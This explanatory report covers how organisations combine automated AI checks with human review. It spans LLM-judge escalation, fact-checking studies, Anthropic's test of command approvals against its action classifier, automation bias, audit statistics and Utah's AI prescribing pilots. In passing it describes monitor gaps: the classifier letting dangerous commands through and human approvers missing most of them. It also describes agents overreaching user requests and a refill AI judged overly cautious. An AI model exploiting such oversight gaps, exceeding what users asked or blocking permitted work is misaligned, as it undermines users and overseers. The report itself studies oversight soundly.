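| Target agreement | Summaries decided | Chatbot comparisons decided |
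|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| 85% | 67.6% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 55.7% | 48.1% |

The researchers did not send the leftover items to people. An organisation that did so would have to review 44% of the summaries and 52% of the chatbot comparisons to reach 90% agreement on the rest. The chain met the 90% agreement target for summaries in 90.8% of runs, close to the 90% of runs that the method guarantees. The guarantee also held when the researchers set the thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on another group's answers, although the share of items the chain judged at the 90% target fell from 48.1% to 31.8%.

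Later results are less reassuring. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the procedure with a chain of newer judges, ending in GPT-OSS-120B, and a target of 85% agreement. The chain met the target in about 90% of runs on two datasets, but in only 73.6% on the summaries and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a collection of paired answers that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers attribute the low figures to the procedure's assumption that agreement rises with confidence, which is sometimes false. They trained a small network to rank the verdicts better, which raised the two figures to 79.2% and 51.6%. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that the same assumption fails when a judge has to pick the best of many answers instead of the better of two.

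For a single judge, though, a failure of this assumption should reduce coverage but not break the guarantee. Suppose that, as the search lowers the threshold, true disagreement first exceeds 10% at 0.90. The search can end at 0.90 or lower only if it wrongly passes 0.90, which happens at most 10% of the time. The misses on HH-RLHF probably have other causes too, such as chaining several judges or chance variation in the test samples.

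### Uncertain cases on which people disagree

The items a judge escalates are often hard for people too. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each chatbot comparison. On average, 90.2% of people sided with the majority on items the judges decided, and 81.5% did on items the judges left undecided. This suggests that the judges' confidence reflects real difficulty, but it also means that a single reviewer's verdict is less reliable on the escalated items.

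Lail separates two reasons for uncertainty. The shop's check may not know the rule about in-ear headphones, in which case one employee's label is very useful. Or the employees may disagree about whether a curt but accurate answer is acceptable, in which case the label depends on who is on duty. The usual uncertainty scores add the two together. Lail uses a statistical model to estimate them separately, and tests it on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. When a tenth of the items went to people, sending those on which the judge lacked knowledge removed 83% more error than sending those with the highest total uncertainty.

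A much simpler rule, choosing the items with the fewest existing labels, did nearly as well. The statistical model may do better on data where the judge is far more accurate on some subjects than others, but Lail found no suitable public dataset to test this.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sending uncertain cases to people made the results more accurate. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

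The automated check was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs with that verdict as the measure of confidence.

The researchers also recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to check the sentences without help from the AI. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of about five ratings per sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%, still well below the AI's 87.7%.

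The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so the researchers used the human verdicts for the 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest. The percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of correct verdicts:

| | 280 least confident | Other 1,638 | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 169 | 1,513 | 1,682 (87.7%) |
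| AI and people | 200 | 1,513 | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The gain can also be calculated directly:

gain = share escalated × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items) = 14.6% × 10.8 points = 1.6 points

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they cut its 236 errors by about 30 because their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the difficult sentences. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

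### Help that leads reviewers astray

The AI had already searched the web for each sentence, so its findings might help the people who checked the uncertain ones. The researchers tested nine kinds of assistance, each with a separate group of about 70 people, and compared them with an unassisted group. Only one kind significantly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences. It showed people the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, and raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%.

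Splitting the sentences by whether the AI was right shows why the other kinds did not help:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. These people relied on the AI too much. Its reasoning helped them when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, the reasoning led many of them to miss answers they would otherwise have got right. Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance with three kinds of assistance: quotations, reasoning and verdicts together; all of these plus the AI's confidence; and the overall verdict with only the confidence. The overall verdict by itself also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not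 significantly.

Every version included a warning that the AI could be mistaken. A bonus equal to an hour's pay for high accuracy did not reduce over-reliance either. Showing people two opposing AI arguments, one for each verdict, avoided over-reliance but did not raise accuracy. This doubled the text, and some people may have ignored it.

The researchers then collected more ratings with the search results and quotations and took a majority verdict again. That majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the improvement from 89.3% probably came from practice rather than the quotations, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

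A later round supports this explanation. The same pool of people's unassisted individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Using the unassisted majority for the 280 sentences now gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, and adding search results and quotations raised it only to 90.5%. Showing everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Assistance that helps new reviewers may therefore be useless or harmful a few months later, so an organisation would need to keep comparing it with no assistance.

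### The MIT experiment

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied which statements an AI should judge alone and what people should see when they judge the others. They used almost 42,000 statements based on Wikipedia, of which 65.4% were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers then adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 were true.

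In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw the AI's probability, could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. From their answers, the researchers estimated how often people are right at each probability. At 0.5, where the AI's answer is no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. But below 0.33 and above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. The best policy on these estimates was therefore to give people the statements between 0.33 and 0.69 and let the AI decide the rest.

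The second stage tested this policy and four others on new participants, who judged eight statements under each.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the probability | 74.7% |
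| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. The results clearly support automating confident cases, which raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with showing people the probability for every statement. They also support having people judge uncertain cases, which raised accuracy by 1.6 points compared with the AI alone. Showing people the probability for those cases made no significant difference.

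People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 0.5, though the researchers estimate that this did little harm to accuracy.

The Google DeepMind participants had the opposite problem, relying too much on the AI when they read its reasoning and verdicts. One likely explanation is that a written argument with sources persuades people more than a bare number does. The cases also differed. The Google DeepMind participants over-relied on the AI for sentences where it was often wrong, while the MIT participants lost most by disregarding it where it was usually right.

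The cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 are specific to this study because they depend on untrained people who spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement. More skilled reviewers would improve on the AI over a wider range. The reference labels also contain mistakes. When the researchers rechecked 50 statements, they disagreed with three of the labels and found three more statements ambiguous or impossible to settle.

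### Errors made with confidence

When only uncertain cases go to people, reviewers never see the errors that a check makes with high confidence. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on about 111 of the 280 uncertain sentences and about 125 of the 1,638 others. More than half of its errors would therefore not have reached reviewers, and even perfect reviewers could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. Based on the shop's reliability table, sending every verdict below 90% confidence to employees would catch at most 54 of the 140 errors.

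A higher threshold would send more of these errors to reviewers, but that helps only if the reviewers can recognise them. In the first round of the study, people and the AI together did better than the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 0.74. When the AI was more confident, people were less accurate than it was, so replacing its verdicts with theirs would have added more errors than it removed.

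A judge's confidence can also be unreliable for a whole type of work. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests a cheap judge that passes uncertain cases to a stronger one, found that every language-model judge tested performed close to chance on prose without a reference answer, yet was still confident. A team that used such a judge to review marketing copy might send very few cases to human reviewers and take the short queue as a sign of quality.

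The reviewed cases also can't show how often the check is wrong overall. The AI erred on 39.5% of the escalated sentences but on 12.3% of all sentences, so an error rate calculated only from the reviewers' records would have been about three times the true rate. The reviewed cases could also hide a decline in accuracy. If the shop changes its returns policy and the check keeps confidently applying the old one, the escalated cases may look the same as before while the accepted answers get worse. To find such errors, employees would have to review a random sample of the check's confident verdicts.

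## How many errors human reviewers catch

Reviewing a check's confident verdicts is worth the effort only if the reviewer notices errors that the check missed. The share of all errors that the person catches and the check misses is the person's added detection:

added detection = share of errors the check misses × share of those misses that the person catches

Human reviewers can add value by catching errors that nothing else would have caught, even if they catch very few. A reviewer who catches half of all errors adds nothing if the automated check already catches the same half.

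### Anthropic's test of command approvals

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of people and an automated check. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of its action classifier on the same commands:

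| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the 1,053 commands and the classifier blocked 89.0%. If a refusal by either one stops a command, together they stop 943, or 89.6%. The testers refused 6 commands (0.6%) that the classifier did not block, while the classifier blocked 800 that the testers did not refuse.

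The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on these as on the commands overall, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. With so few cases, the true share of misses that testers would catch could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, but even 11% would raise total detection by only about one percentage point.

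These figures assume that a command needs approval from both the person and the classifier. Many systems instead let a person overrule the automated check, which can reduce detection. If the testers had reviewed only the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, and had made the same decisions, they would have let 800 of them run.

A warning from the classifier would probably have made them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. For one group of 44 people, a model allowed eight of the actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved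 those seven 46% of the time.

Blocking all ten automatically would have stopped every excess, but also three of the eleven actions that the task required. The participants let nearly all the required actions through, so they raised fewer false alarms, but they also stopped fewer excesses. Some of their approvals may have been sensible. For example, 84% of participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most travellers would hardly mind.

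### Approvals in ordinary use

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is weak evidence of carelessness on its own. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approves about 99% of the actions it examines. The test with planted commands is more informative because the right answer was always to refuse.

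Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. They probably read plans more closely, although a user can reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach.

Many users had also stopped reviewing commands before Anthropic changed the default, so the classifier isn't replacing human review for them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

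Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

This supports the experiment, but less strongly than it seems. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose ten sessions of each kind contained serious harm, and the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 classifier sessions, including all the harmful ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. People who chose the classifier may also have used Claude for different work, and the model that graded the sessions may have made mistakes.

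### How far the result applies

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The company benefits if customers let the agent work longer without interruption. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the argument about approvals convincing, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's other security claims.

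The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code was not theirs and a mistake could not hurt them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, 31% of whom reported being more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. People may be even less careful in a test environment that belongs to somebody else. As far as Anthropic reports, none of the testers was trained to review commands, so the 13.6% is weak evidence of how a security engineer would perform.

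The test also covered only one kind of error. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but in ordinary work it is often hard to know what the user wanted. Deleting a folder, for example, is disastrous if the user meant a different one. Users have an advantage over any classifier in judging this, but they can't use it on a command that a vendor has swapped in.

The 52 real cases that Anthropic used in March 2026 are closer to this situation, because the classifier's nine misses often came from misreading the user's consent. Employees' added detection on this set would be 17 percentage points if they had refused all nine actions at the time, and zero if all nine were flagged only afterwards. Anthropic does not report how many were refused and how many were flagged later. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so it cannot be used to measure how often employees approved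 something they should have refused.

Anthropic does not recommend dropping human review everywhere. In March it called the classifier arguably a step backwards for anyone who was carefully approving every action. In August, despite the new results, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice makes sense if people pay more attention to such changes than the testers did to a routine-looking prompt. The survey by Salerno and colleagues offers some support for that, since 77% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, though people often overstate how careful they are.

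### Why people miss errors

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Tiredness may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start. It also can't explain most of the misses, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

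Attention declines during a monotonous watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by asking people to watch a clock-like hand for an occasional double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Eric Brandwine, a security engineer at Amazon, says the work of people who approve AI agents' actions similarly goes from good to poor "pretty quickly" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in removing human checkpoints.

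People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, people expect the next one to have none and stop searching sooner.

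A browser game gives a rough idea of how well people catch dangerous commands when they are common. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), about 34% of the commands players saw were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Anthropic's testers, who had one dangerous command per session, missed 86%. Rarity is probably part of the reason for the gap, but the players also knew they were looking for threats, and some caught every threat only by refusing many safe commands too. In real work, dangerous commands may be rarer than one per session.

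Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests without enough scrutiny. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied it by having 2,784 people review suggested emissions figures taken from tables in company reports. Requiring some reviewers to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it. Permission prompts have a similar imbalance, because approving a command takes one keystroke, while refusing it may mean finding another way to do the job.

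Expertise does not always protect against automation bias. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it.

Experts may also adopt an AI's view without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI agent. At four points where two methods were defensible, a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The practitioners chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Neither option was wrong, so the experiment does not measure missed errors, but a reviewer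 who has adopted the agent's reasoning is unlikely to catch a mistake in it.

Sometimes even an attentive reviewer misses an error because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, and even a careful reader cannot judge it without opening the script. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or amount, and people who decided on every action blocked 60% of those that went too far. However, there were only 18 actions and seven of them went too far, so the clear wording was not the only thing that helped.

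### Where reviewers add more

Trained specialists can catch many of a check's misses when they examine the material for themselves. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women that Karin Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, two radiologists and an AI program each assessed every woman's mammograms. Screening found cancer in 269 women:

| Who assessed the mammograms | Cancers found |
|---|---|
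| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| AI and one radiologist | 261 |
| AI and two radiologists | 269 |

One radiologist caught 15 of the AI's 23 misses, or 65%, compared with 5% for Anthropic's testers. The 65% is somewhat too high because the total leaves out cancers that nobody spotted, but 15 more women did get a diagnosis. The radiologists were useful because they found different cancers from the AI. Comparing totals would have made them look dispensable, because the AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists did. Cancer is rare in screening too, so human review can still be useful when errors are rare, if the reviewers have the training and time to search properly.

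People may also catch more errors when they review a plan instead of single commands. Suppose the shop's manager tells an agent not to email customers about a new returns policy yet. The agent exports a list of addresses, drafts a message and connects the list to a mailing tool that sends drafts automatically at noon. Each step looks harmless, so a manager who sees one prompt at a time may approve them all. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that an approval request restate what the user wanted and show what the action would do in combination with earlier ones.

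Plans also take less attention to review than commands do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A manager who reads one plan carefully may well catch more errors than one who skims 50 commands.

Deciding further in advance does not always help. Yan had a third group set standing rules before the day began, such as whether the assistant could spend money. For each of four categories, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions one at a time, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked only 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action. Nobody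 has yet measured how many errors people reviewing plans catch that a classifier would miss, so the 39% rejection rate is only weak evidence that plan review works better.

Reviewers can also take the cases that are hardest for an automated check. In the Google DeepMind study, the fact-checkers reviewed the sentences on which the AI was least confident.

### Approvals given by habit as labels

A company could use reviewers' approvals and refusals to train or test its classifier. If Anthropic had used its testers' decisions this way, it would have labeled 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands "safe". A classifier that allowed everything would then have matched 86% of the labels. Anthropic's own classifier would have matched 23%, and 800 of its correct blocks would have counted as false alarms. Training on these labels would make a classifier more likely to let dangerous commands through.

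A test set made only from refusals would make the classifier look better than it is, because the dangerous commands that people notice tend to be ones it also catches. It missed six of the 143 commands that testers refused, or 4%, but 11% of all the dangerous commands.

Refusals in ordinary use are even harder to interpret. Suppose users see a million permission prompts, 1,000 of them for dangerous commands, and refuse 3% of all prompts. If they catch dangerous commands at the testers' rate, only about 136 of their 30,000 refusals will be for dangerous commands. In the other cases, the user may have wanted a different file or a different approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach, which would also make recorded refusals more useful as labels.

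Approvals are ambiguous too. In the same survey, 34% of practitioners had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% approved them by default. The researchers conclude that people may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, tiredness or deadline pressure, so a system should not treat repeated approvals as proof that the user wants the same decision in future.

A short calculation shows how little a habitual approval is worth. Before anyone reviews a command, its chance of being dangerous is 1 in 1,000. Suppose that a reviewer approves 86.4% of dangerous commands and 97% of harmless ones:

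chance that an approved command is dangerous = (0.001 × 0.864) ÷ (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.97) = 0.089%

The approval lowered the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,120. If the reviewer caught 90% of dangerous commands, an approval would lower it to about 1 in 9,700. More approvals from the same tired users would not help much, since they would probably miss the same commands again.

Labels can also lose value when reviewers see a model's suggestion first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled passages from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them. Scoring the model against their labels significantly raised its measured performance, although the model had not changed.

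Higher agreement between reviewers would not reveal this problem. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people divided videos into labelled segments. Their agreement with each other was 0.67 with AI suggestions and 0.62 without, where 1 is a perfect match. Their match with the consensus of all the annotators barely changed, at 0.64 and 0.63. The suggestions may have removed trivial differences about where a segment began or led everyone towards the same mistakes.

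To get better labels, a company can give commands from finished sessions to reviewers whose only task is to judge them. The reviewers should see what the user asked for and what the command would do, but not the classifier's verdict. The company can mix in commands whose danger it already knows, as Anthropic's vendor did, and use the results to estimate how much to weight each reviewer's labels.

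## Moving from full human review to sampling

An organisation can work out which items are worth a person's time if it knows roughly how often its automated check errs and how many of the remaining errors its reviewers catch. It can start by reviewing every item, then review fewer as the evidence builds up.

### When a review is worth its cost

A person should review an item if:

chance it is wrong after the check × chance the reviewer catches the error × loss avoided > cost of the review

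Of the answers that the shop's check accepts, 7.7% are bad. Suppose an employee would catch 60% of these, a bad answer costs the shop $5 on average, and reading an answer takes $0.40 worth of time. Reviewing an accepted answer is then worth 0.077 × 0.6 × $5 = $0.23, less than the $0.40 it costs, so the shop should normally send these answers without review. Review breaks even when an answer has a 13% chance of being bad ($0.40 ÷ (0.6 × $5)), so riskier answers should still go to an employee.

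Suppose a medical AI renews prescriptions, and one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm the patient. Each of these errors does $200,000 of harm, and a physician's review costs $10 and catches half of them. Each review then prevents an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $100 of harm, ten times its cost. With the other figures unchanged, review would cost more than it saves only if harmful errors were rarer than 1 in 10,000.

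Reviewing a case often avoids less than the full loss from an error, because someone else, such as a pharmacist, might have caught it anyway. Timing also matters. A physician who reads the case a day after the pharmacy fills the prescription can still correct a slightly high dose, but may be too late to prevent a dangerous interaction with another drug.

The result also depends heavily on the reviewer. If the physician caught only 5% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands its classifier missed, the review would be worth $10 and would barely cover its cost. It would then make sense to try improving the review before considering dropping it. Reviewers also delay some sound renewals. If the physician wrongly delays 5% of them, at $20 each, every review costs about $1 more.

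The hardest number to obtain is the chance that an item is wrong, because people have to review items to find out.

### Why random audits have to continue

The rule counts only the error that a review might catch in the item itself. But a review also produces a label, and an organisation still needs labels after routine review ends. Without them, it won't discover the check's confident errors or notice when the check gets worse. The correction formulas for automated scores also need recent labels.

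The shop should therefore draw an audit sample at random from everything the check has decided, including the answers it rejected, and hide the check's verdict from the employees who review them. They can review some groups more heavily than others, provided the shop allows for this when it adds up the results. Suppose an improved check decides 10,000 answers in a month:

| Check's confidence | Answers | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
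|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 9 | 450 |
| Low | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 40 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 380 | 49 | 650 |

The estimated error rate is 6.5%. Dividing the 49 errors by the 380 reviews would give 12.9%, about twice as high, because uncertain verdicts make up more than half of the sample but only a tenth of all verdicts. Confident verdicts appear much less likely to be wrong, but they account for more than two thirds of the estimated errors across all verdicts.

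### What a clean sample rules out

An audit that finds no errors does not show that there are none. If the true error rate were 3%, a random sample of 100 cases would contain no errors 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8% of the time. A clean sample of 100 therefore excludes, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. For a clean sample of n cases, the limit is:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

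For 500 clean cases, this gives about 0.6%. Both limits assume that the reviewer would have noticed every error. If the reviewer catches only some of them, the limit has to be divided by the share caught:

| Cases with no error found | Reviewer catches all errors | Catches half | Catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 22% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
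| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.2% |

The last column uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. If reviewers catch errors at that rate, they could find none in 100 cases even if one case in five contained an error.

These limits make it very hard to justify ending review where errors are grave. In the prescription example, review is no longer worthwhile once harmful errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000. If physicians catch half of these errors, the organisation would need about 3 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.5) = 60,000 reviewed cases with no harmful errors found to show that the rate is that low. A smaller trial can show that the system isn't terrible, but the decision to stop reviewing every case then rests partly on other grounds, such as the limited range of drugs or the pharmacist's check.

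Small audits are also slow to reveal change. Suppose the error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, and physicians who catch every error audit 100 renewals a month. If two errors in a month set off an alarm, it will go off in 60% of months after the rise and in 9% of months when nothing has changed. With 200 audits a month and an alarm at three errors, the figures are 76% and 8%. The number of audits matters far more than the share of cases reviewed. For example, reviewing 10% of 300 renewals gives only 30 audits, and finding no errors in them rules out only error rates above about 10%.

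### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah allows companies to test AI products under temporary exemptions from state rules. Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in autumn 2026 in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations in real cases.

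The state's general description of such pilots, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, differs in several details. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. A company can apply to move on only after physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no hard stops over hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that makes the AI refuse a case or hand it to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant or under 18. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

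If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. There would be even less evidence on hard stops, because only some patients should trigger one. If one patient in 20 does, 500 patients provide 25 tests, and passing all 25 rules out only miss rates above about 11%.

On the other hand, most errors in this pilot should do little harm. The AI chooses from a short list of creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it cannot prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. A patient who gets the second-best cream loses some time and money. Under the decision rule, this supports light sampling of ordinary cases. A missed hard stop could do more harm, so it would make sense to test those rules separately with invented patients who should trigger them, rather than wait for enough real ones.

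Doctronic's refill pilot, which started in January 2026, covers more dangerous medicines. Its original list had 192 drugs, including blood thinners and treatments for heart failure. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot change the dose, start a new drug or renew controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets out how human review is to decline. A fact sheet from the same office gives the terms for Legion, a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs.

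| Pilot | Physician approves before issue | Physician reviews afterwards | Later | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, new acne treatments | First 100 patients | Second stage of 500 patients | Weekly sample | At least 95%, in the state's general terms |
| Doctronic, refills (original terms) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | 5–10% each month | No figure |
| Legion, psychiatric refills | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Monthly random sample | Above 98%, then above 99% |

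Doctronic's agreement requires it to measure how often physicians agree with its AI but doesn't set a minimum rate. Legion, by contrast, can have at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests, which would rule out true disagreement rates above about 3.6%, and at most nine in the next 1,000, which would rule out rates above about 1.6%.

Counting all 192 of Doctronic's drugs together also meant that 250 patients averaged only 1.3 per drug, so the AI could have left the first stage without a physician ever checking how it handled some drugs. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move on, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must still approve the move. This is an improvement, since a clean record in one group no longer helps another group advance. The state also removed butalbital,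 a headache drug, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

### What the refill pilot has found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they asked for more information, and a second physician then reviewed the case. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it. Physicians considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated on clinical grounds.

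Only the 97% figure would meet the 95% agreement requirement in the state's general terms, and neither figure would be enough for Legion. The 97% is generous, because only the cases that the first physician questioned got a second opinion. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician questioned nine, and the second approved about six of those nine. If second physicians had also read the other 91 and questioned 9% of them, they would have questioned about eight more, and both physicians would have approved only 83.

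Not every disagreement is an error by the AI. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that most disagreements carried mild risk. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but said the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

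All these results come from a small sample that the company's own physicians reviewed, and the state has started an independent review. The physicians also used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a worrying blood test, the physician might approve the renewal for the same reason the AI did. Access to the patient's health record could reveal such errors, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make this access a condition of the pilot.

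The most direct criticism came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. Its members argued that every refill calls for a new clinical assessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it began. The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every refill.

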